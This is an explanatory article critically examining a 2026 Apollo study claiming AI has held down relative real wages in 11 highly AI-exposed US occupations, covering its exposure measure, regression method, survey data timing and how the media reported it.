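# Is AI holding back US wage growth? The July 2026 Apollo study and the evidence around it

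## What did the study claim, and how was it reported?

In the summer of 2026 Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the asset manager Apollo Global Management, published *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Edlich and Slok (2026) estimated the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on American pay by comparing 11 occupations in which people use AI heavily with 310 others from 2015 to 2025. They reported that from 2023 onward pay in the 11 occupations fell 6.7% behind pay in the rest, after inflation, and that they could detect no loss of jobs. They attributed the pay gap to employers keeping the gains from AI for themselves by holding pay down.

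Slok, Apollo's chief economist, released the paper on 30 July 2026 through The Daily Spark, his daily note on markets and the economy. Apollo published it as a white paper on its own website, not in a journal, and the last page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily Apollo's.

A second round of coverage came in mid-September. On the technology site TechRadar, Hale's (2026) *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* added "and reducing living standards" to the same headline. The wording suggests that the study is the Apollo paper, whose subtitle is "Early Evidence from Observed Adoption" and whose closing discussion mentions living standards. CNBC covered the study at about the same time. According to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report, CNBC named Edlich and Slok and noted that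 they call their conclusion early evidence.

### Real wages, exposure and significance

A nominal wage is the sum on the payslip, and a real wage is that sum adjusted for inflation to show what it can buy. Someone whose salary rises 3% in a year when prices rise 4% has had a nominal raise but a real pay cut of about 1%. The distinction matters here because nominal pay rose in almost all the occupations that Edlich and Slok examined.

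The 6.7% is also a gap between two groups of workers, not a fall in pay. If real pay rises 8% in one job and 1% in another, the second falls about 7% behind, though workers in both jobs can buy more than before.

Research on AI and work usually treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor maintains, breaks about 830 occupations into 20 to 30 tasks each and rates each task's importance to the job. An occupation's AI exposure score measures the share of those tasks that AI could do, or that people already do with AI. Edlich and Slok use scores from the AI company Anthropic, which draws on records of how people use its model Claude. They call an occupation high-exposure if its score is at least 0.5, meaning that people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Eleven occupations qualify, including computer programmers,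 customer service representatives and financial analysts.

Estimates like the 6.7% have a standard error, which measures their uncertainty. Economists usually call an estimate statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, because chance alone would seldom produce an estimate that large if the true effect were zero. An estimate below that threshold may still reflect a real effect, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from noise.

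### The numbers

On pay, the main estimate clears the bar easily: 6.7%, with a standard error of 1.8.

Edlich and Slok estimate a relative fall in employment of 6.4%, nearly as large as the one for pay, but with a standard error of 8.7. Those two numbers imply a conventional 95% range from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The appendix gives some idea of why the range is so wide. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of computer programmers fell 17.2%, while the number of financial and investment analysts rose 16.9%. The abstract fairly describes the result as "no detectable employment effects". But when announcing the paper, Slok (2026) wrote that employment levels in these occupations "remain unchanged", which is a stronger statement than the estimate can support.

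Apart from the headline figure, the claim that low earners lose most drew the most attention. Edlich and Slok split the occupations into four groups by pay before 2023, and separately by type of work, then repeated the comparison within each group.

| Occupations compared | Gap in real pay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 321 | −6.7% | 1.8 |
| Lowest-paid quartile | −10.7% | 3.1 |
| Second quartile | −5.7% | 4.3 |
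| Third quartile | −4.0% | 2.3 |
| Highest-paid quartile | −2.8% | 2.8 |
| Service occupations | −24.3% | 3.6 |

The figures for the lowest-paid quartile and for service work are statistically significant by the usual standard. The figure for the third quartile is significant only by a looser standard, and the other two are not significant by either. The study's text gives 5.4% for the second quartile, which does not match its own table, and news reports used the 5.4% figure. Low earners may well have fared worse than high earners, but the study falls a little short of establishing this. The gap between the lowest-paid and highest-paid quartiles is 7.9 points, which is 1.9 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent, just below the usual threshold for significance.

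The 24.3% figure for service occupations is the most dramatic in the paper and the least usable. Edlich and Slok warn that the group is small and urge caution about the result. By the standard occupation codes, only one of the 11 high-exposure occupations belongs to the service group, medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes. The childcare workers, waiters and police officers the paper gives as examples of service work have not lost a quarter of their pay. Childcare workers have an exposure score of 0.01 in the appendix, near the bottom of the scale, and their real pay rose 4.4% between 2022 and 2024.

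Edlich and Slok count 5.8 million affected workers, meaning everyone employed in the 11 occupations. They did not check which of these workers had fallen behind. They give the count as 3.7% of the labor force, but it is 4.0% of the 145 million workers they use as the total. They also estimate $28 billion a year in lost labor income, which they call a conservative lower bound. They get this figure by multiplying the estimated 6.7% pay gap by the number of affected workers and their average pay, so if the 6.7% is too high, the $28 billion is too high in the same proportion.

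To explain their findings, Edlich and Slok write that firms seem to be "capturing AI productivity gains through wage compression rather than workforce reduction". By wage compression they mean employers holding pay down. On this account, a worker with AI gets more done and keeps the job, but the extra value goes to the employer. This could be right, but Edlich and Slok infer it from pay and headcounts by occupation. The study contains no data on productivity, profits or how any firm sets its pay.

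### What the authors concede

Edlich and Slok state their main limitations in a few sentences near the end. Their measure of AI use comes from a single company, so they think it understates exposure. They could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations to a score. They also say the years after 2023 "may be partially confounded by post-pandemic labor market dynamics", meaning the aftermath of the pandemic could account for some of the gap.

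The authors say that because they relied on one company's data, AI may reach further than their scores suggest. They also argue that the missing occupations are mostly small and that no whole sector is absent. The pandemic is a more serious limitation because it could itself explain the result, but early coverage left it out. On the day of release, Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, mentioned the single data source, the 321 occupations and the small service sample. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* listed the same three limitations and called the authors candid about them.

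The high-exposure side of the comparison consists of 11 occupations. That number is missing from the authors' own list and appears only in the appendix, while the abstract mentions 321 occupations and millions of workers.

### Did Slok change his mind?

Slok had spent the first half of 2026 arguing that AI was hard to find in economic data. In February, as Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that AI was everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data. He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large listed companies outside the "Magnificent 7" technology companies. On 29 May, Slok's (2026) *Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses* cited weekly employment figures from the payroll company ADP and said AI was creating work through the Jevons paradox, the tendency of people to use more of something in total once it becomes cheaper. Apollo's *Where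 Is the AI Jobs Crisis?* followed on 9 June, arguing that a jobs crisis would mean collapsing job openings and climbing unemployment, and that the opposite was happening.

Slok's view on jobs, at least, did not change, although Lichtenberg told this story under the heading "An economist changes his mind". The May note found no job losses, and the July paper found none that it could detect. The July paper added the claim about pay. The May note's only remark on pay was that the data center boom was pushing up salaries for AI experts. On 3 September Apollo (2026) published another note by Slok along the same lines, citing a New York Fed survey in which 34% of service firms using AI were retraining staff and 4% reported layoffs. In that note he called downward pressure on wages in exposed occupations, without much harm to employment, "our core view".

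Slok's February remark about profit margins is harder to reconcile with the paper. The pay data end in 2025, so if firms had been capturing AI's gains since 2023, they were already doing so when he looked at their margins and saw no sign of them. Perhaps $28 billion a year is too little to show up in margins. The paper has no profit data that could settle the question.

### From 11 occupations to living standards

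Much of the coverage combined several claims that need separate evidence. These include the claims that pay has lagged in the high-exposure occupations, that AI caused the lag, and, most broadly, that AI is lowering pay, and therefore living standards, across the United States.

Edlich and Slok measure the lag and attribute it to AI, describing their work as "early causal evidence", so reporters who wrote that AI was slowing pay were repeating the study's own claim. That claim assumes that pay in the 11 occupations would have kept up with the others without AI, and the study's caveat about the pandemic is a reason to doubt this. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* raised a different doubt on the first day, suggesting that data center construction may be pushing up the pay of electricians and builders, which would widen the gap without slowing pay in the 11 occupations.

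The paper compares one set of occupations with another and removes any change common to all of them in a given year, so it does not measure pay or living standards nationwide. If AI had raised or lowered everybody's pay by the same percentage, the estimate would be the same. Living standards also depend on hours, taxes, benefits and what others in the household earn, none of which Edlich and Slok studied. In their closing discussion, they look ahead to more occupations becoming heavily exposed to AI and write of "potentially profound implications for income inequality and living standards".

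Reports of that sentence became less cautious over time. Axios quoted it intact on release day, including the word "potentially". By 17 August, The Star's *AI isn't taking your job* (2026) was advising leaders to plan for "expected declines" in income inequality and living standards. This turned a possible implication into a forecast and also garbled it, since the authors fear a rise in inequality. Hale's September headline kept a "could be" but presented a study as providing early evidence on both wage growth and living standards. The paper has no early evidence on living standards, only that one sentence of speculation.

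On 8 September, a Fortune (2026) article about inequality and the backlash against data centers extended the claim from the most exposed jobs to wage growth in general. It said corporate margins were high because firms had used AI as cover to raise prices while keeping wages flat, "not because AI made companies more productive". This is close to the opposite of Edlich and Slok's reading, in which AI makes workers more productive and the firm keeps the gains.

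Other reports stayed closer to the paper. PYMNTS's *Apollo Economist Says AI Affecting Wages More Than Employment* (2026) kept to the contrast between pay and jobs. Lichtenberg compared the study with an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and co-author of the exposure score that Edlich and Slok use. McCrory had concluded a few days earlier that the US labor market had "not yet taken a visible hit from AI", citing unemployment of 4.2%. Lichtenberg noted that both findings can be true, because relative pay can fall in a few occupations while unemployment stays low.

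CNBC's coverage seems to have been the most careful. According to 凤凰网's summary, CNBC acknowledged that existing data do not show that AI caused the slowdown in American wages, and it asked outside economists about the study. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, thought AI could plausibly push down pay in some jobs but considered Apollo's sample too small for a convincing conclusion. Daron Acemoglu of MIT said there was no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly affected the wages of any industry or group. But he expected that in the United States, with its fluid job market and thin safety net, the damage might eventually show up more in lower pay than in lost jobs, which is the pattern Edlich and Slok believe they have already found.

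## How does the study decide which jobs are exposed to AI?

Edlich and Slok used an AI exposure score that Anthropic had published in March 2026, and compared the 11 occupations that scored above 0.5 with the 310 that scored below it. If the wrong jobs are in the higher-scoring group, the 6.7% measures something other than the effect of AI, even if the rest of the work is careful.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

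Most earlier scores rate what AI could do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could at least halve the time needed for each task in O*NET. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked ten applications of AI to the abilities each job requires. According to Edlich and Slok, Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues compared the wording of job descriptions and job advertisements with that of AI-related skills.

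The main objection to these ratings is that a job can score high on any of them even if nobody in it has ever used AI, so some researchers work from records of use instead. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues sorted conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant by the kind of work involved, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude. Scores based on usage are lower for almost every occupation. Edlich and Slok call observed usage the most accurate measure, but they do not test its accuracy.

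Their own table of correlations is a reason for caution, because Anthropic's score agrees less with the other four scores than those four agree with one another. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall in exact step, and 0 would mean that there is no such link between them. Across occupations, Anthropic's score has a correlation of 0.55 with Felten's, 0.63 with Eisfeldt's, 0.65 with Eloundou's and 0.55 with the Copilot score. The correlations among the other four range from 0.66 to 0.87. The Copilot score is therefore closer to the three ratings than to Anthropic's score, although these two are the only ones in the table that draw on actual use.

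Anthropic's score may differ from the others because it captures something real that they miss. Even so, a study that used Copilot records might well have ended up with a rather different set of high-exposure jobs.

### How Anthropic's score works

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, call their score observed exposure. Both are economists at Anthropic, and they build the score as follows:

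1. They start from the O*NET task lists for about 800 occupations.
2. They look up how Eloundou and colleagues rated each task: 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it could not. Only tasks that AI could in theory speed up can count.
3. They check whether Anthropic's records contain enough work-related use of Claude for the task. If not, the task counts as zero.
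4. They give full weight to use in which Claude does the task on its own, and half weight to use in which a person works through it with Claude.
5. They average the results over the whole job, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes up.

Suppose a hypothetical job has three tasks. Workers spend half their time on a task that people hand over entirely to Claude, 30% on a task that people do with Claude's help, and 20% on a task that hardly appears in the records. The job's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

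Edlich and Slok describe the score more simply, as the share of an occupation's tasks that people do with AI, weighted by importance. By that description, the invented job would score about 0.8. They also call the score the Anthropic Economic Index, which is the name of the usage data that go into step 3. They present it as an alternative to theoretical measures, although it is partly based on one of them. Including that measure makes little difference in practice, because Eloundou and colleagues considered 97% of the tasks in Claude's records feasible.

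The half weight matters more, because an occupation can score below 0.5 even when Claude use covers more than half of the job. If people worked with Claude's help on tasks filling 90% of their time, but never handed one over completely, their occupation would score 0.45 and count as low-exposure. Edlich and Slok are right that a score of 0.5 or more means Claude use covers at least half of the job.

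Massenkoff and McCrory chose these weights to measure "AI displacement risk", the risk that AI takes over a worker's tasks. Edlich and Slok's explanation of the pay gap is about people who work with AI, a kind of use that gets half weight.

In their notes, Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge "judgment calls" at every step, including how much use is enough and how much more automation should count. They report that occupations rank in nearly the same order whichever choices they make. This is more reassuring for a study that picks out the most exposed quarter of workers, as theirs does, than for one with a fixed cutoff. If help from Claude counted in full, many scores would rise and more than 11 occupations could pass 0.5, even if the order stayed the same.

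### What Anthropic's economists found with it

Massenkoff and McCrory used the score to check whether unemployment has risen among exposed workers. Using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, they compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure to the 30% whose jobs score zero. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the change is not statistically significant. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. They also varied the cutoff for counting workers as exposed, from the median up to the top 5%, and still found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

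Massenkoff and McCrory found some evidence of an effect on workers aged 22 to 25, though not much. The rate at which these workers started new jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely significant difference. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people may have stayed in the jobs they had, taken other jobs or gone back to school. The technology site TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of this result three days after publication because its labels were swapped, so the first version showed the pattern reversed.

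McCrory updated these results in a July 2026 essay. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, McCrory still found no sign in newer government data that unemployment had worsened in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He wrote that hiring of young workers in exposed roles had softened over the past year, but he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". His explanation was that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, so people still have to direct the complex work and catch mistakes.

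None of this bears on the pay result, because Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment and hiring and did not study wages.

### The 11 high-exposure occupations

These are the occupations that score at least 0.5, with Edlich and Slok's figures for their share of the labor force.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Share of labor force |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | 0.24% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | 1.73% |
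| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | 0.14% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | 0.12% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.65 | 0.33% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | 0.03% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives (non-technical products) | 0.63 | 0.70% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | 0.08% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | 0.25% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 0.52 | 0.05% |
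| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | 0.02% |

Customer service representatives make up 1.73 of the 3.7 percentage points, which works out to 47% of the affected workers. Together with the sales representatives, they are about two-thirds. The paper says 5.8 million workers bear the cost of AI, and most of them answer customers' calls and messages or sell goods to businesses. Programmers, the usual example in debates about AI and jobs, are about one in 15.

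Software developers score 0.29, which puts them in the comparison group, even though computer programmers have the highest score of all. The scores can differ this much because the official job classification treats the two as separate occupations with separate task lists. Most people will still find it odd that a study of AI and pay puts software developers in the low-exposure group.

Several other occupations fall just below the 0.5 cutoff. Information security analysts score 0.49, web developers 0.48 and technical writers 0.47, while statistical assistants score 0.51 and count as exposed. Edlich and Slok took the cutoff from the consulting firm PwC and give no reason why an effect on pay should begin there.

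### The missing occupations

Edlich and Slok's study covers 321 occupations, while each of its data sources has roughly 800. They attribute the gap to privacy, explaining that Anthropic withholds scores for occupations with little data. They therefore regard the missing jobs as niche and rare.

The paper's list of the 321 occupations does not support this. Bartenders, dishwashers, waiters, janitors, heavy truck drivers and electricians are all absent, though none is rare. The list includes only three occupations with a management code: chief executives, general and operations managers, and legislators. The paper gives waiters and financial managers as examples of jobs in its sample, but neither is on the list.

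A more likely explanation for some of the gaps is that the match dropped the jobs with the lowest scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 30% of workers are in occupations with a score of zero, such as bartenders, dishwashers and lifeguards. Only two of Apollo's 321 occupations, surveyors and legislators, have a score that rounds to zero. This would not explain the missing managers, many of whom presumably use AI.

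Whatever the cause, the comparison group lacks most of the workers least exposed to AI, the group that Massenkoff and McCrory chose as their own benchmark. The effect on the pay estimate depends on how pay moved in the missing jobs, which the paper cannot show. The comparison also has no electricians, which weakens Axios' early suggestion that data center construction was widening the gap by raising their pay. It does include construction laborers and plumbers.

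### One company's users

The score depends on what people do with Claude, and Claude's users are not typical of everyone who uses AI at work. For example, they write a lot of code. Edlich and Slok say Anthropic is the only AI provider to have released usage data for public research, but their own tables include a score from Microsoft Copilot data. OpenAI had also released figures on the tasks people use ChatGPT for by February 2026. Edlich and Slok could at least have repeated the analysis with the Copilot score.

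A better check is to ask workers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 employed Americans in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents gave their occupation, saw the ten most important O*NET tasks for it, and reported which of those they did and which they regularly used AI for. The results don't fit neatly with Anthropic's scores.

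| Occupation | Observed exposure | Workers who use AI on the job | Group in the Apollo study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | 81% | High |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | 30% | High |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | 27% | High |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.65 | 79% | High |
| Information security analysts | 0.49 | 85% | Low |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.43 | 8% | Low |
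| Software developers | 0.29 | 79% | Low |
| Chief executives | 0.03 | 80% | Low |

The table somewhat exaggerates the problem because its occupations are not typical. Its survey figures come from Bick and colleagues' lists of the occupations that use AI most and least, and of those whose AI use differs most from an earlier exposure rating. Some of the percentages may also be based on only a few dozen answers, because the lists include any occupation with at least 20. Still, the Apollo study puts programmers and software developers on opposite sides of its comparison even though they are about equally likely to use AI. Customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the workers the study counts as affected, use AI less than the average for all workers, which was 45% in May 2026.

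Both figures for customer service could be right. Massenkoff and McCrory say they increasingly see the job's main tasks in API traffic, the requests that companies' software sends to Claude. Much of this traffic probably comes from chatbots that answer customers directly. If so, representatives would be competing with AI rather than using it, which would justify the high score and give a good reason to expect pressure on their pay. But Edlich and Slok's reason is that employers capture the productivity gains from workers' use of AI, and a representative who never uses AI has no such gains to capture.

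Bick and colleagues also object more generally to scores that draw on chat logs. The software that sorts the chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with the data for a research project, the professor's own O*NET list includes a matching task, researching topics in the field. But the software may well file the chat under data analysis, a task that O*NET gives to other occupations. Those occupations then appear to use more AI than they do, and professors less. Designing computer systems makes up about 17% of all use in the Claude logs that Bick and colleagues examined, while the most common task in their survey makes up 4%.

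Across 332 kinds of task, the correlation between the survey and the Claude logs is only 0.34. The correlations for the ChatGPT and Copilot logs are even lower, at 0.11 and 0.10. Bick and colleagues conclude that exposure measures of this type are "likely inaccurate", and they name Edlich and Slok among the researchers who use them.

The criticism does not directly apply to observed exposure, which uses data from August and November 2025, because Bick and colleagues tested an Anthropic release from March of that year. They also compared each task's share of AI use, not the finished scores for occupations. A few tasks with very large shares pull down the correlation of 0.34, which rises to 0.57 when only the order of the tasks is compared. The older ratings of what AI could do match the survey better than Edlich and Slok's dismissal of them suggests. Felten's, published before ChatGPT existed,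 accounts for 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations.

### A score from 2025 for the years since 2015

Edlich and Slok give each occupation one exposure score for the whole period from 2015 to 2025, so a job is high-exposure in every year or in none. The supposed effect of AI starts in 2023, but the usage data are from the second half of 2025, more than two and a half years later.

The occupations that used Claude most in late 2025 may not be the ones that used AI most in 2023, when the study begins to count AI's effects. AI use grew a lot in between. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on the same survey, puts the share of workers using AI for their jobs at 33% in August 2024 and 45% in May 2026.

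The late date also makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Suppose some industries had a bad 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, held down pay, and later turned to AI to save money. Their occupations would have high scores in 2025 and weak pay growth since 2023, so AI would appear to have caused the weak growth. The opposite could happen if firms were most eager to automate the jobs whose pay was rising fastest. Ratings of what AI could do have their faults, but they do not depend on which employers later adopted it.

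### Does a score that is too low make the pay gap too small?

Edlich and Slok knew that surveys and chat logs give different results, because they cite an earlier version of Bick and colleagues' paper. They reply that the scores "likely understate the breadth" of AI use and are therefore a conservative lower bound.

This answers only half of the objection. Missing data from other AI companies would make scores too low, but chats filed under the wrong occupation make some scores too low and others too high. A score that is too high could wrongly place a job among the 11.

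Even if every score were too low, the 6.7% estimate would not necessarily be too small. The scores only sort jobs into two groups, so the error depends on how pay moved in the jobs that ended up in the wrong one. If AI has also held down pay in some of the comparison jobs, that group understates what pay would have been without AI, and the true effect is larger than the estimate, though probably not by much. As a rough calculation, if a tenth of the 310 comparison jobs had suffered the same loss as the 11 exposed jobs, the true figure would be about 7.4%.

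But if AI has raised pay in the misplaced jobs, the estimate is too large. Software developers, for example, may earn more because AI makes them more productive, and counting their raises in the comparison group would make the 11 occupations look worse than they should. The paper does not show which of these cases is closer to the truth, so the 6.7% is not necessarily a lower bound, even if the score understates AI use.

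The number of affected workers would rise if more occupations qualified as high-exposure, but the estimated loss per worker could also change. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the estimated pay gap shrank to 1.9%.

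## How was the 6.7% figure calculated, and what does it measure?

Once each occupation had a score, Edlich and Slok compared pay before and after the start of 2023 using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in pay in the 11 high-exposure occupations and subtracts the change in the other 310 over the same years. The comparison therefore accounts for long-standing pay gaps, such as programmers earning more than receptionists, and for shocks that hit everyone, such as inflation in 2022.

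### The regression

The equation for pay is:

log(real wage) = α + β(Post × Exposure) + occupation effect + year effect + error

Each observation is one occupation in one year, such as data entry keyers in 2019. The terms mean the following:

- The real wage is the occupation's average annual pay, adjusted for inflation. Taking its logarithm lets the regression compare percentage changes instead of dollar amounts.
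- α is a constant that sets the general level of pay.
- Post is 1 for the years 2023 to 2025 and 0 for the baseline years, 2015 to 2022.
- Exposure is 1 for a high-exposure occupation and 0 for any other. Post × Exposure is therefore 1 only for the 11 occupations from 2023 onward.
- The occupation effect removes lasting differences in pay between occupations.
- The year effect removes anything that changes pay by the same percentage in every occupation that year.
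- The error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The occupation and year effects are the "fixed effects" in the paper's abstract. β is the part that Edlich and Slok attribute to AI.

They add no other controls. They argue that the occupation effects already cover traits that hardly change, such as a job's education requirements, while things that do change might themselves be results of AI. The latter is a standard concern, but without other controls, β also picks up anything else that affected pay in the 11 occupations differently after 2022, including the aftermath of the pandemic.

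In an invented example, real pay in the comparison jobs rises from an average of 100 in the baseline years to 103 from 2023 to 2025, while real pay in the exposed jobs falls from 100 to 96.35. In logarithms, the comparison jobs gain 0.030 and the exposed jobs lose 0.037, so β is −0.0667, or −0.067 rounded, matching the study's estimate. The 6.7% in the headlines is this logarithmic figure. In ordinary percentages, 96.35 is 6.5% below 103, so the logarithmic figure is close enough for changes of this size.

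Adjusting pay for inflation doesn't change β, because Edlich and Slok divide pay in every occupation by the same consumer price index, and the year effects would remove a common rise in prices anyway. The 6.7% therefore doesn't measure whether anyone's pay kept up with prices.

### The estimates for pay and jobs

Edlich and Slok use 3,296 observations to estimate a β of −0.0667 for pay, with a standard error of 0.0181. They run the same regression with employment in place of pay and get −0.0639, with a standard error of 0.0870.

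The employment estimate is much less precise than the pay estimate because headcounts vary far more than pay does. Between 2022 and 2024, the standard deviation of the change across the 321 occupations was 13.8 percentage points for employment and 6.1 for real pay. The employment estimate has a standard error of 0.0870, so employment in the exposed occupations would have had to fall about 16% behind for the result to be statistically significant, and a real loss of one job in ten would probably have gone undetected.

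The study provides good evidence of a relative fall in pay, if its method is sound, but very little evidence either way about jobs. Edlich and Slok also found no significant effect on jobs at the two other cutoffs they tried, and they conclude that their choice of cutoff does not explain the result. But these estimates are all imprecise and come from the same data, so even together they are not evidence that there was no effect.

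### Is it a growth rate?

The figure appears in the paper's abstract as a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" and in its results section as wages growing "about 6.7 percentage points slower", the version Axios used. Both wordings are misleading if taken literally. A 6.7% decline in growth would be tiny, for example from 3% a year to 2.8%. If growth were 6.7 points slower every year, wages in the exposed occupations would have fallen about a fifth behind by 2025.

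β is neither of these. It is the average gap in pay levels in 2023–2025, minus the average gap in 2015–2022. Very different histories can produce the same number, as in these two invented cases:

| Year | Exposed jobs' pay relative to others: sudden drop | Exposed jobs' pay relative to others: steady slide |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| 2024 | −6.7% | −6.7% |
| 2025 | −6.7% | −10.0% |
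| Average, 2023–2025 | −6.7% | −6.7% |

In the first case, exposed workers stop losing ground after a year, while in the second they lose another 3.3 points every year, and the gap in 2025 is already 50% larger than the headline figure. The difference matters for planning a career or a policy, but β can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### A group or a score?

The number may have a bigger problem. Edlich and Slok write in their appendix that Exposure is a yes-or-no variable with a cutoff at 0.5, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this.

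They also ran the regression separately for blue-collar occupations and report a pay coefficient of −0.38, which is not statistically significant. None of the 11 high-exposure occupations is blue-collar, so a yes-or-no Exposure variable would be 0 for every blue-collar job in every year, and β could not be estimated. That regression must have used something that differs among blue-collar jobs, probably the exposure score itself, which goes no higher than 0.12 in that group.

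Edlich and Slok say they re-ran the same regression for each group, so the main estimate probably uses the score as well. A note under their main results also mentions an "AI Exposure Score" term. If so, β would be the predicted pay gap between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1. The highest actual score is 0.75, for computer programmers.

The gap for the actual 11 occupations would then be about 3.1%, less than half the headline figure. Their average score, calculated from the published tables, is 0.63, against about 0.15 for the other 310, and multiplying the difference of 0.47 by 6.7% gives the smaller gap. This reading would also help explain why the estimate shrank to 1.9% when Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff to 0.4.

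All of this is an inference from the tables, and the study's regression code would show whether it is correct. If it is wrong, the blue-collar result needs another explanation.

### Would pay have moved in parallel without AI?

Whichever variable the authors used, difference-in-differences depends on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, which here means that pay in exposed and other occupations would have changed by the same percentage after 2022 without AI. Nobody can observe that outcome, so researchers usually check whether pay in the two groups moved together beforehand. If pay in the exposed occupations was already falling behind in 2017 or 2019, it would probably have kept falling behind in 2023 even without AI, and β would include that older trend as well as any effect of AI.

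A modest trend that began before 2023 could produce this estimate. The middle of the baseline period is 5.5 years before the middle of the later one, so if pay in the exposed occupations had slipped by 1.2 points a year from 2015 to 2025, β would be about −0.067 even if nothing new had happened in 2023. The fixed effects would not remove a slow drift in one group of occupations. The occupation effects remove constant differences between occupations, and the year effects remove changes common to all of them.

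The usual check is an event study, which estimates the gap separately for each year. A gap that stayed flat up to 2022 and then dropped would support Edlich and Slok's reading, while one that widened steadily from the start would suggest an older trend. They include an event-study chart for pay in their appendix, but they never discuss it in the text or give the yearly estimates in a table. They also do not mention parallel trends. This is a serious omission for a paper that offers "early causal evidence", because the causal claim depends on that assumption more than on anything else in the regression.

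### Where the pay data come from

The pay data come from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a US government survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*, the survey covers full- and part-time employees but excludes the self-employed, people who work for private households, and most of agriculture.

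Pay in the survey includes commissions, tips and production bonuses, but not overtime, benefits or other bonuses. For most occupations, the Bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying the average hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. A worker whose hours fall from 40 to 30 a week loses a quarter of their income, but their annual pay in the survey stays the same. The survey records the average pay of whoever holds the job at the time and does not follow individuals, so the average can fall because raises are small or because better-paid workers have left.

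The Bureau surveys one panel of 180,000 to 190,000 workplaces each May and another each November. A single panel is too small to produce reliable figures across roughly 830 occupations, so each year's estimates combine the latest six panels, which cover three years and about 1.1 million workplaces.

### How much of the "2023" data predates ChatGPT?

Most of the May 2023 wage data predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2023 OEWS Estimates* list six survey panels, from November 2020 to May 2023. The November 2022 panel covers the pay period that includes 12 November, so only the May 2023 panel, with about 17% of the sampled workplaces, describes pay after ChatGPT's release.

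| Estimates for | Panels combined | Panels after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | November 2020 to May 2023 | 1 of 6 |
| May 2024 | November 2021 to May 2024 | 3 of 6 |
| May 2025 | November 2022 to May 2025 | 5 of 6 |

Half of the survey panels used for the three years that Edlich and Slok treat as the AI period predate ChatGPT. Four of the six panels in the 2023 estimates were also used for the 2022 baseline, which draws on panels from November 2019 to May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' notes for that year.

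The Bureau raises pay from earlier panels in line with recent trends, but it calculates these trends for 22 broad groups of occupations, not for each occupation. For example, if an employer reported its programmers' pay in 2021, the 2023 estimates raise that pay by the average increase for all computer and mathematical occupations. If programmers' pay had been growing more slowly than that of software developers, who are in the same group, the updated figure would not reflect this.

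As a result, the survey probably understates any sudden change in one occupation. Suppose pay in the exposed occupations had dropped by 10% at the end of 2022 and stayed there. If all panels counted equally, the published data would have shown a gap of roughly 1.7% in 2023, 5% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2025, an average of 5%. An average of 6.7% would have required a real drop of about 13%.

The drop needed would be smaller if it also lowered the trend for a whole occupational group, or if recent panels counted for more. Recent panels do count for more when the Bureau estimates pay at workplaces that did not respond or were not sampled. In those estimates, a response from the newest panel gets six times the weight of an otherwise identical one from the oldest.

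If AI did cause the measured gap, its true effect on pay may be larger than the estimate. But a drop of around 10% in the pay of millions of workers, starting within weeks of ChatGPT's release, is hard to believe, especially since far fewer people used AI at work in 2023 than in 2025.

### The paper's description of the survey

OEWS surveys about 375,000 establishments a year, for a three-year total of 1.1 million. Edlich and Slok give the three-year total as the annual figure. They also say the survey excludes small firms, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates* say only that larger employers are more likely to be in the sample.

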